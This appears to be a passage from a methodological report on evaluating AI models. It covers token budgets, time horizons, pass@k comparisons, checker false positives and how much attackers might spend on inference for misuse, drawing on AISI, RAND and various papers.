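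The fairer starting point depends on what evaluators usually do. TerminalBench limits the time for each task, not the tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues converted each time limit by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached it. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest task limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, close to the bottom of the range. For a typical TerminalBench task, a starting point of around 1 million tokens is more realistic, and the table understates how much the usual limits hide.

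### What a cap does to time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's best-known version uses a success rate of 50%, while AISI's uses 80%. To estimate a horizon, the evaluator fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes on capture-the-flag and similar tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

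A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. Tasks that take people ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The relationship is loose, and the data include only tasks that some agent had solved.

AISI then estimated horizons at different token budgets, counting only the successes achieved within each budget. At the current frontier, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If "steeper" refers to the exponential growth rate, a horizon that appears to double every five months at the lower budget would double about every three months at the higher one.

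The trend changes because a low cap reduces newer models' scores more than older models' scores. A model that makes no progress after its first 2 million tokens gets the same score if the evaluator stops it at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve harder tasks than their predecessors on all six benchmarks analysed, and succeeded more consistently on all but HealthBench. The newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six.

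The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In its earlier article, AISI wrote that without the lower cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The effect is also visible in that article without curve fitting. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and when AISI removed the cap, it always solved the sixth as well.

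AISI deliberately keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens, though it says this understates what models can do. A constant cap makes results comparable over the years, and a low one leaves room to tell strong models apart. This is reasonable for ranking models, as long as nobody reads the score as the most a model can achieve. It is less satisfactory for measuring the speed of progress, because the measured speed changes with the cap.

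### Projecting from small budgets

In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposes evaluating models by plotting performance against compute. He also wants preparedness frameworks, which set out how developers will handle dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use at high compute.

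The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting matched the score of Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting, for about $1,200 instead of $4,800, according to The Decoder. A table with only each model's highest score would leave out that difference in price.

Measuring a curve costs more than measuring one point, but the cost isn't always prohibitive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives an average cost of around $10 for a run capped at 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Longer tasks and higher caps cost more, and AISI suggests that evaluators may need to estimate results at large budgets by extrapolating from smaller ones.

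The simplest projection is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

S(B) = a + b × log₂ B

As before, S(B) is the score with budget B. The slope, b, is the number of points gained each time the budget doubles. AISI's success rates on cybersecurity tasks rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling.

Whether the line continues depends on how many of the remaining tasks the model can solve with more tokens, and the slope at small budgets may be a poor guide to that number. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model can solve 20 with up to 1 million tokens each and another 20 with between 1 and 10 million. If only five more need between 10 and 100 million tokens, and the model can't solve the other 55 at any budget, it will score 45 at 100 million, compared with the 60 that a straight line predicts.

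AISI's software results allow a rough test of the method. The test is crude because AISI gives one figure for both benchmarks, a 25% improvement between 1 and 10 million tokens. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of tokens, going from 16 to 30 million should add 27% as much. For SWE-Bench Pro, that predicts a further gain of 6.8 points if the 25% means percentage points, or about 3.6 points if it means a relative increase, because scores ended at around two-thirds. The actual gain was 0.3 points, so the projection was much too high on either reading. For TerminalBench, the method predicts a gain of 3.4 or 1.8 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, and the actual gain was 1.3.

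*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar slowdown in four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures improvement on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A natural baseline is to make independent attempts and keep the best, which always adds 400 points when the number of attempts is multiplied by ten. For example, if one person keeps the best of ten attempts and another makes only one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins with odds of 10 to 1.

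Several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget when budgets were small, so working continuously was better than starting again. By the largest budgets, every agent's average gain had fallen below 400 points per tenfold increase. Their solutions were still improving, but extending a line through the early results would have overestimated the later gains.

Projections can also be too low. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded zero at every budget and projected zero for 100 million. Counting the steps a model finishes gives earlier warning.

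To justify a projection, an evaluator could take models whose full curves are known, fit a line to the low-budget part of each curve, and check how well it predicts the rest. The test should include recent models, because they use large budgets differently from older ones. Running a few of the hardest tasks at the full budget would also help. AISI says it is developing methods for forecasting from runs with smaller budgets, but it still lists whether such forecasts work as an open question.

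### When a plateau is real

A flat curve may mean that more computation can't help, or that the evaluation gave the model no good way to use it. McFadyen and colleagues classify a curve as still growing if

(S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2 ≥ 1 percentage point

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as growing only if the last doubling of the budget adds at least 0.3 points. Each SWE-Bench Pro curve comes from only 500 attempts, so a single success can decide the result. One success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points, which counts as flat, and two add 0.4, which counts as growing. This may be why Opus 4.5 counted as growing only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it.

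How attempts end is often more informative. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of attempts ended with a correct answer and 31.0% ended because the model kept repeating itself. Only 0.3% used up the 30 million tokens. The extra allowance added almost nothing to the score because the models hardly used it. The scaffold had already prompted the models to try a substantially different approach, but another scaffold might have done this more effectively. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34.5% of attempts ran out of tokens, so a higher cap could plausibly have raised the score.

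The plateau on HealthBench looks real, since all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Allowing more than one answer did add 14.2 percentage points to the share of attempts that reached a set standard, but nearly all of that gain came within the first three answers. McFadyen and colleagues suggest the plateau may have occurred because the models lacked the necessary medical knowledge, the model grading the answers couldn't recognize further improvement, or the scaffold was unsuitable.

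Reasoning settings can also produce an apparent plateau. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which agents forecast world events, found that GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning setting rose to "high", but "xhigh" did not improve accuracy further. The setting only influences how much the model reasons in one run, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from spending the money in other ways, such as combining forecasts from several runs.

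Evaluators can trace a curve by recording the score at different points in one long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did, or by making separate runs at each budget. METR notes that the two methods give the same curve only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. A person with a day to finish a job plans differently from one with a week. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

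AISI and Irregular propose using cost per success to choose a token cap. This cost is high with a very small budget, which produces few successes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that won't succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success can be well below the budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. In AISI's experiment, around 8% of the tasks were solvable only with between 10 and 50 million tokens.

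### One score and a record of everything else

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how to report a fixed-budget score without discarding results from larger budgets. The benchmark has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and software checks the result. It gets one attempt per problem and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours, whichever comes first.

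Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the others solved none. Epoch AI also tested Astra less systematically, using larger budgets and various changes to the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
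| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI lists these results separately and keeps Astra's score at 3%. Some problems received more attempts than others, and the other four models got no extra attempts. Astra solved two problems on every attempt, often for well under $300, while the other three needed both a higher cap and some luck. Most of the money went to problems Astra never solved, and it completed 172 attempts at 56 of these.

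The expected cost of a solution depends heavily on what one counts. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, estimates it at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Dividing the total spending by the five problems solved gives more than $44,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom also disclose an error in how they enforced the budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software used those of an earlier model, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. They recalculated the costs afterwards and removed a solution to problem 1 from the score because it had cost $405. They couldn't correct for the effect on the model's planning. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 still available, and it might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance.

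The correction also raises the run's estimated cost. The paper gives roughly $20,000, which is 68 problems at $300 each. At Astra's actual prices, 65 unsuccessful attempts at $545 to $572 each total $35,000 to $37,000.

Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), has a third list for solutions by other people and organisations. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had a solution from some source, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A solution on this list shows that someone can solve the problem, but not what a given model can do for $300.

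### What to report

Published evaluations often omit the information needed to interpret a score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including research papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 69% of the sources, no time limit in 77% and no cost cap in 93%. Nearly half omitted the number of answers a model could submit.

A useful report would state:

- the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts, and how much the system actually spent, including on failures;
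- the unit, with the types of token that count towards the limit or the date of the prices;
- what feedback the system received, and which submission determined its score;
- every rule that could end an attempt, how often each one did so, and whether the system knew its remaining budget;
- the score at several budgets, including half the cap and the full cap, and the number of successes behind any difference between them.

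Readers can use the last item to judge whether the score was still rising. If it was, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

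## When can pass@k be compared with pass@1?

A model that solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks on the first attempt might solve 60% with ten attempts at each, and a report could truthfully give either figure. Comparing one system's pass@k with another's pass@1 is fair only if the comparison includes the cost of the extra attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced both HumanEval and what is now the standard way to estimate pass@k. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. Then

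pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and two are correct. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, 56 include only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The estimate of pass@1 from the same attempts is 0.20.

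A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.67 in this case, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. If the model's true chance of success is 20% per attempt, its true pass@5 is 0.67. The number of successes will vary from one set of ten attempts to another, and the first formula will give 0.67 on average, while the simpler one will give only 0.59.

Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. With fewer attempts, the estimate is less precise. If the number of attempts equals k, the estimate for a task is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise.

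The best sampling settings depend on k. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that the best temperature for one model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature helps pass@100 because it makes the attempts more varied, and only one of them has to be right. An evaluator who calculates both scores from the same runs, and so at the same temperature, will probably understate one of them.

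### Why the curve flattens while the cost rises

Making k attempts costs up to k times as much as making one. With a checker, the system can stop at the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is

(1 − (1 − p)^k) ÷ p

which comes to 3.4 when p is 20% and k is 5. Without a checker, the system doesn't know when to stop and has to pay for all five.

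The benefit of extra attempts depends on how difficulty varies between tasks. In the earlier 100-task example, the baseline always solved 30 tasks, solved 20 half the time and never solved the other 50. Its pass@1 was 40% and its pass@10 about 50%. A model with a 40% chance on every task would have the same pass@1, but its pass@10 would be over 99%. Real benchmarks are usually closer to the first case. The model solves the easy tasks on the first attempt, and the tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly ones it rarely or never solves.

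This means that nobody can work out pass@k from a benchmark's average pass@1. The calculation requires the number of successes on each task.

### Picking the right answer

After ten attempts at each task, the baseline in the example has produced a right answer for about 50 of the 100 tasks. A perfect checker would select those answers and score about 50, so pass@k is the most that any method of choosing among the k answers could achieve. Picking one of the ten answers at random would score 40, the same as a single attempt, at ten times the cost.

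Majority voting can score anywhere between these scores, depending on the wrong answers to the 20 uncertain tasks. If they all differ from one another, the right answer is nearly always the most common, and the score is close to 50. If they are all the same for a given task, the vote is right about half the time, and the score stays near 40.

Voting can even do worse than a single attempt. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its pass@10 is 97%, but a vote among many of its answers will almost always be wrong.

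Another method, best-of-k, uses a separate model trained to score answers, and submits the answer with the highest score. Unlike voting, it can choose a right answer that appears only once. But a larger k also produces more wrong answers, and the method fails if one of them scores highest.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the method of selecting a program matters for Codex-S, a model trained to write short Python functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the benchmark's unit tests were used to select a program. When the researchers instead selected the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. This method needs no tests, but its gain over a single attempt was only about a sixth as large.

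### Many cheap attempts or one expensive one

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on a much larger scale, with up to 10,000 per problem. Its best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from Python projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a relatively cheap model, solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

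They also compared prices, using the same scaffold for all three models:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Cost per attempt | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.0072 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts with the cheap model solved more issues than one attempt with either expensive model, for less than a third of the money. But the 29.6% is a pass@5, and the benchmark's own tests determined whether any of the five attempts had succeeded. A programmer with a new bug may not have a test that shows whether it has been fixed. Choosing one of DeepSeek's five attempts at random would solve only 15.9% of the issues, fewer than either of the other models solved.

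The task also affects whether many attempts with a small model are better than a few with a large one. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using the same total inference compute for each. The smaller model solved more problems on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger one was almost always better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

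Pass@k can be far above usable performance when users have no checker to pick out the right answers, as in the experiments on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote, with a scoring model, and with a vote weighted by the scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement any of these methods achieved was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

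Brown and colleagues published their SWE-bench Lite attempts, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) later used them to measure how quickly the curve flattens. It fits the share of unsolved issues with a power law:

1 − pass@k ∝ k^(−α)

The estimate of α is 0.12, compared with 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval. Halving the number of unsolved tasks takes about eight times as many attempts when α is 0.34, and more than 300 times as many when it is 0.12. Repeated attempts therefore looked much more efficient on HumanEval's short problems than on realistic software work, where each attempt averaged about ten steps.

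### When checkers accept wrong answers

Stopping at the first answer that passes the tests works only as well as the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, examines the effect of false positives, cases where a checker accepts a wrong answer.

Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and is wrong but passes the checker with probability f. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

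p ÷ (p + f)

With p at 10% and f at 5%, this is 67%. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100%, but the system's actual accuracy can never exceed 67%. With ten attempts, pass@k is 65% and actual accuracy is 54%.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and another set of short programming problems, MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through the much more thorough tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the thorough ones. For some of the weaker models, even the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single program by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have brought those models up to GPT-4o's level.

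False positives also become more common as k rises. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and accepted programs for the remaining hard ones were more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit on the number of attempts by giving each correct program a value of 1, subtracting a penalty for each false positive, and treating computation as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a small penalty, it was much higher for some models, including Code Llama. If the penalty is high enough, it is best to make no attempts. In the example above, an attempt has a 10% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 4, so it loses 0.1 on average.

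These findings also qualify the earlier result that simple retries matched complicated coding agents on HumanEval. Kapoor and Stroebl, who worked on both papers, acknowledge in the later one that it weakens the case for retrying to improve accuracy. But the agents in the earlier comparison also used imperfect tests, so the later findings don't show that those agents were better than retrying.

HumanEval has only about eight tests per problem, and Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect. A better checker raises the ceiling on accuracy, and a proof verifier, which accepts only valid proofs, removes it. Tests can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had known correct solutions that failed the tests. Such errors waste attempts, but they don't limit accuracy in the same way, because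 the system can keep trying until a correct answer passes. Tests that can give different results for the same program are more dangerous, because a wrong program might pass on a lucky run. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had such tests.

Using a language model as the checker doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that models judging programs could reject a wrong one, then accept it after superficial changes that left its behaviour the same, such as adding meaningless code to make it look more complex. A system that makes many attempts has many chances to get a wrong program past such a judge.

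Even a fairly reliable judge is more likely to accept at least one wrong answer when it grades more attempts. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong answers is 18%. McFadyen and colleagues considered this risk because a small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded two of their benchmarks. They had two stronger models re-grade a sample of 2,374 answers from Humanity's Last Exam and 537 from HealthBench, and concluded that grading errors did not explain the large gains from repeated attempts on those benchmarks.

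### One budget, divided among ten attempts

When one attempt is compared with ten, the ten usually get ten times the total budget. McFadyen and colleagues instead held the total budget constant and divided it equally among 1, 2, 5 or 10 attempts. With 10 million tokens, for example, one attempt could use all 10 million, or ten could use 1 million each. The table gives the average over six models at the largest budget for each benchmark. The last column gives the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

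| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Difference in points | Ten overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
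| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

Dividing the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question. Attempts there can be short, and a fresh start may lead to a different answer. The other three involve working with files and programs over many steps. On these, an attempt with a tenth of a small budget ends before the model has made much progress, so a single long attempt is better until the total budget is large. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is only two more successes out of 72.

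The token limits are equal, but the number of tokens used may not be. On Humanity's Last Exam, fewer than 5% of attempts used all 5 million tokens, and most of the rest ended because the model kept repeating an answer or gave a correct one. A single attempt that stops early leaves the rest of its budget unused, but when one of ten attempts stops early, the other nine can still use their shares. Some of the 18.9-point gain may therefore come from using more tokens. A baseline that started a new attempt whenever the old one got stuck, until the budget ran out, would use the budget better than a single attempt does.

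The ten-attempt scores are also based on the assumption that someone can recognise a correct answer. This is realistic for much of the work in TerminalBench, which can be tested by running programs, but less so for expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where a user would have to choose among ten answers. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among a model's submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

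Newer models gained less from dividing the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which would be −1 if each model gained less than every older one, and 0 if there were no trend. It was −0.73 on TerminalBench, −0.60 on FrontierMath, −0.47 on both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. Six models make 15 pairs, so a τ of −0.73 means the newer model gained less in 13 pairs, and −0.33 means it gained less in 10. The agreement between benchmarks makes the trend more believable, but they all tested the same six models.

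On FrontierMath, three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. Newer models seem to make better use of a long attempt, and they solve more tasks on the first try, which leaves fewer for further attempts to solve. An evaluator who always divides the budget among many short attempts could therefore underestimate these models.

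### When a larger k reverses the result

The choice of k can change which of two models looks better. The best-known case involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of fine-tuning. The model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training raises the probability of the kinds of responses that led to correct answers.

An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. A base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 60 tasks and no chance of solving another 40. After training, it has a 50% chance on 40 of those 60 tasks but can no longer solve the other 20.

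| Attempts per task | 1 | 4 | 11 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 | 21 | 41 | 60 |
| Trained model | 20 | 38 | 40 | 40 |

With one attempt each, the trained model solves more than three times as many tasks as the base model. The base model needs four attempts to match that score, but with 11 or more attempts each, it solves more tasks than the trained model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256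 fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, instead raised the score at every k. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to investigate the limits of a model's ability, not its practical value. A user who can make only one attempt, or can't check the answers, would still be better off with the trained model.

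One objection is that base models may reach correct answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On this measure, with another language model judging the reasoning, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

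At large k, a model may get some answers right by luck. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt but 57% with 10,000. Many of those correct answers were probably guesses.

But guessing doesn't easily explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On primary-school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the reversal in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues note that a different team's trained model kept its lead over the base model on recent programming problems. The reversal may therefore depend on the training and the benchmark as well as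 on guessing.

A second reply, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), argues that agents that search for information can learn strategies that more attempts alone won't supply. Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, gave it up to five rounds of searching, and made 64 attempts at each test question. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, they found the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. The trained and base models were about equal at pass@1, but at pass@64 the trained model scored 81% and the base model 77%.

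The evidence for this lead is weak, however. Of the 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved, and the base model solved one that the trained model never solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions to the same 200 questions is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, and the reverse was true of one question. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

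Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. An evaluator can't determine everything a model could ever solve from a finite number of attempts, but can measure how many problems each model solves for a given amount of money.

The dispute remains open. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached", although it also discusses newer training methods designed to exceed them.

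### Restating a comparison when k differs

Brown and colleagues' headline result compares 250 attempts by DeepSeek, which scored 56%, with a single attempt by another system, which scored 43%. The 250 attempts cost $1.80 per issue, which would have paid for ten attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 13 with GPT-4o in the same scaffold. An equal-cost comparison would therefore set DeepSeek's pass@250 against Claude's pass@10 or GPT-4o's pass@13. We can't infer Claude's score with ten attempts from its 26.7% with one. The price table is stronger evidence for repeated attempts because the cheaper model scored higher and cost less in total.

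Yue and colleagues also compare different values of k, to estimate how much better training could become if it made the base model's rare successes reliable. They subtract a trained model's pass@1 from its base model's pass@256, and the difference is more than 40 points for every training method they tried. The base model gets 256 times as many attempts, so this difference doesn't show that it is the better choice.

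The same problem can arise in a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model's capabilities and risks. Suppose a system card gives a new model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks as 60% at pass@12, and an older card gives its predecessor's score as 45% at pass@1. The 15-point difference doesn't show which model is better, let alone by how much. Depending on how difficulty varies between the tasks, the predecessor's pass@12 could be anywhere from 45% to over 99%, and the new model's pass@1 could be anywhere from about 7% to 60%.

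Given the number of successes on each task, Chen and colleagues' formula can be used to calculate both models' scores at the same k, as long as each model made at least k attempts. An equal-cost comparison must also adjust for price. If an attempt costs $2.00 with the new model and $0.50 with its predecessor, 12 attempts with the new model cost as much as 48 with the old one, so the new model's pass@12 should be compared with the old model's pass@48. If users won't have a checker, the evaluator should compare the answers that each system would submit. If a failed attempt does damage or reveals an intruder, pass@1 may be the more relevant figure, even if another attempt would be cheap.

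## Which cost levels matter for misuse?

When assessing misuse, evaluators should base the budget on what the person or group who might do the harm would spend, rather than choosing one to suit the benchmark, as they usually do. That amount depends on what the person or group stands to gain, how much money they have, and several costs that benchmarks leave out.

### When an attempt is worth making

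An attacker who weighs costs against benefits will go ahead if

P × V > F + n × (c + t) + L

P is the chance that the whole effort succeeds, and V is what success is worth to the attacker. F is the one-time cost of building or adapting the system, n is the expected number of attempts, c is the inference cost of each attempt, and t is the cost of testing each result. L is the expected loss from being caught.

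V also applies to attackers who aren't seeking money. For a group that wants to cause damage, V is the most it would pay to succeed. An attacker also needs enough money to keep trying until an attempt succeeds, so it may be unable to afford even a profitable effort.

Costs other than inference affect how much inference is worth buying. AISI writes that a model with a success rate of 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Suppose these are the chances of success on each attempt at one task. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average, so a run with 2 million tokens might cost about 40 cents. The table shows the expected total cost for an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds.

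| Testing and risk, per attempt | Short attempts (5%, $0.40) | Long attempts (30%, $10) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 | $33 |
| $10 | $208 | $67 |
| $100 | $2,008 | $367 |

Short attempts are more cost-effective if failure costs nothing, but long attempts are cheaper once testing and risk add more than about $1.50 to the cost of each attempt. An attacker therefore has reason to stay at the low-cost end of the capability curve when retries are free, and to buy more expensive attempts when each failure is costly.

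### A ladder of actors

The research organisation RAND set out a ladder of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each level includes everything that the levels below can do. The scale combines funding, expertise, number of people, infrastructure and existing access. The top three levels are:

| Level | Typical operations |
|---|---|
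| OC3 | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year |
| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a total budget of up to $1 billion. RAND created the levels to describe who might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and did not estimate what anyone would spend on running one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later used the same levels for the theft of research know-how. To apply them to misuse, an evaluator has to decide how much of each actor's budget would be spent on inference.

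Brown (2026) writes in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that a dedicated state actor "can easily spend $10M on inference", whereas safety evaluations typically have budgets below $100. He gives no calculation for the $10 million, but it is only 1% of the OC5 maximum. RAND also cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Ten million dollars would be 1.3% to 2.5% of that, which seems affordable for a high-priority target.

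$10 million is 100,000 times as much as $100, or almost 17 doublings. Published capability curves cover a much smaller range, so they give direct evidence about individuals and small groups, but estimates of what a state could achieve are mostly projections.

A ladder based on money alone would also miss important differences. A disgruntled employee may have little money but already have access that an outside group would struggle to get. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought that threats involving people, such as staff who give away information, were highly feasible at all five levels.

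States may also pay less for an attack than its market price suggests. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for buying or developing a way to break into a web browser. A state that already has the tools and infrastructure has paid most of F in the cost condition, so one more attack costs it much less.

The number of actors at each cost level also matters. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, but RAND points out that at least one success is more likely when many groups try. If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. An operation that thousands of people can afford may therefore be more dangerous than one that only a few states can afford, even if each attempt is much less likely to succeed.

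### What cyber tests cost

In AISI's tests with a 50-million-token cap, every run cost less than $60. The security company Irregular, which ran similar tests with AISI, capped turns, at 1,000 a run, rather than tokens. Its easier challenges cost less than $1 a run on average, and most of the others cost up to $20, although a few approached $100.

These budgets are large for an evaluation, but even an individual attacker with modest savings could pay for many such runs. Evaluations are expensive because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and repeated runs. An attacker interested in one target doesn't have to pay for the other tasks.

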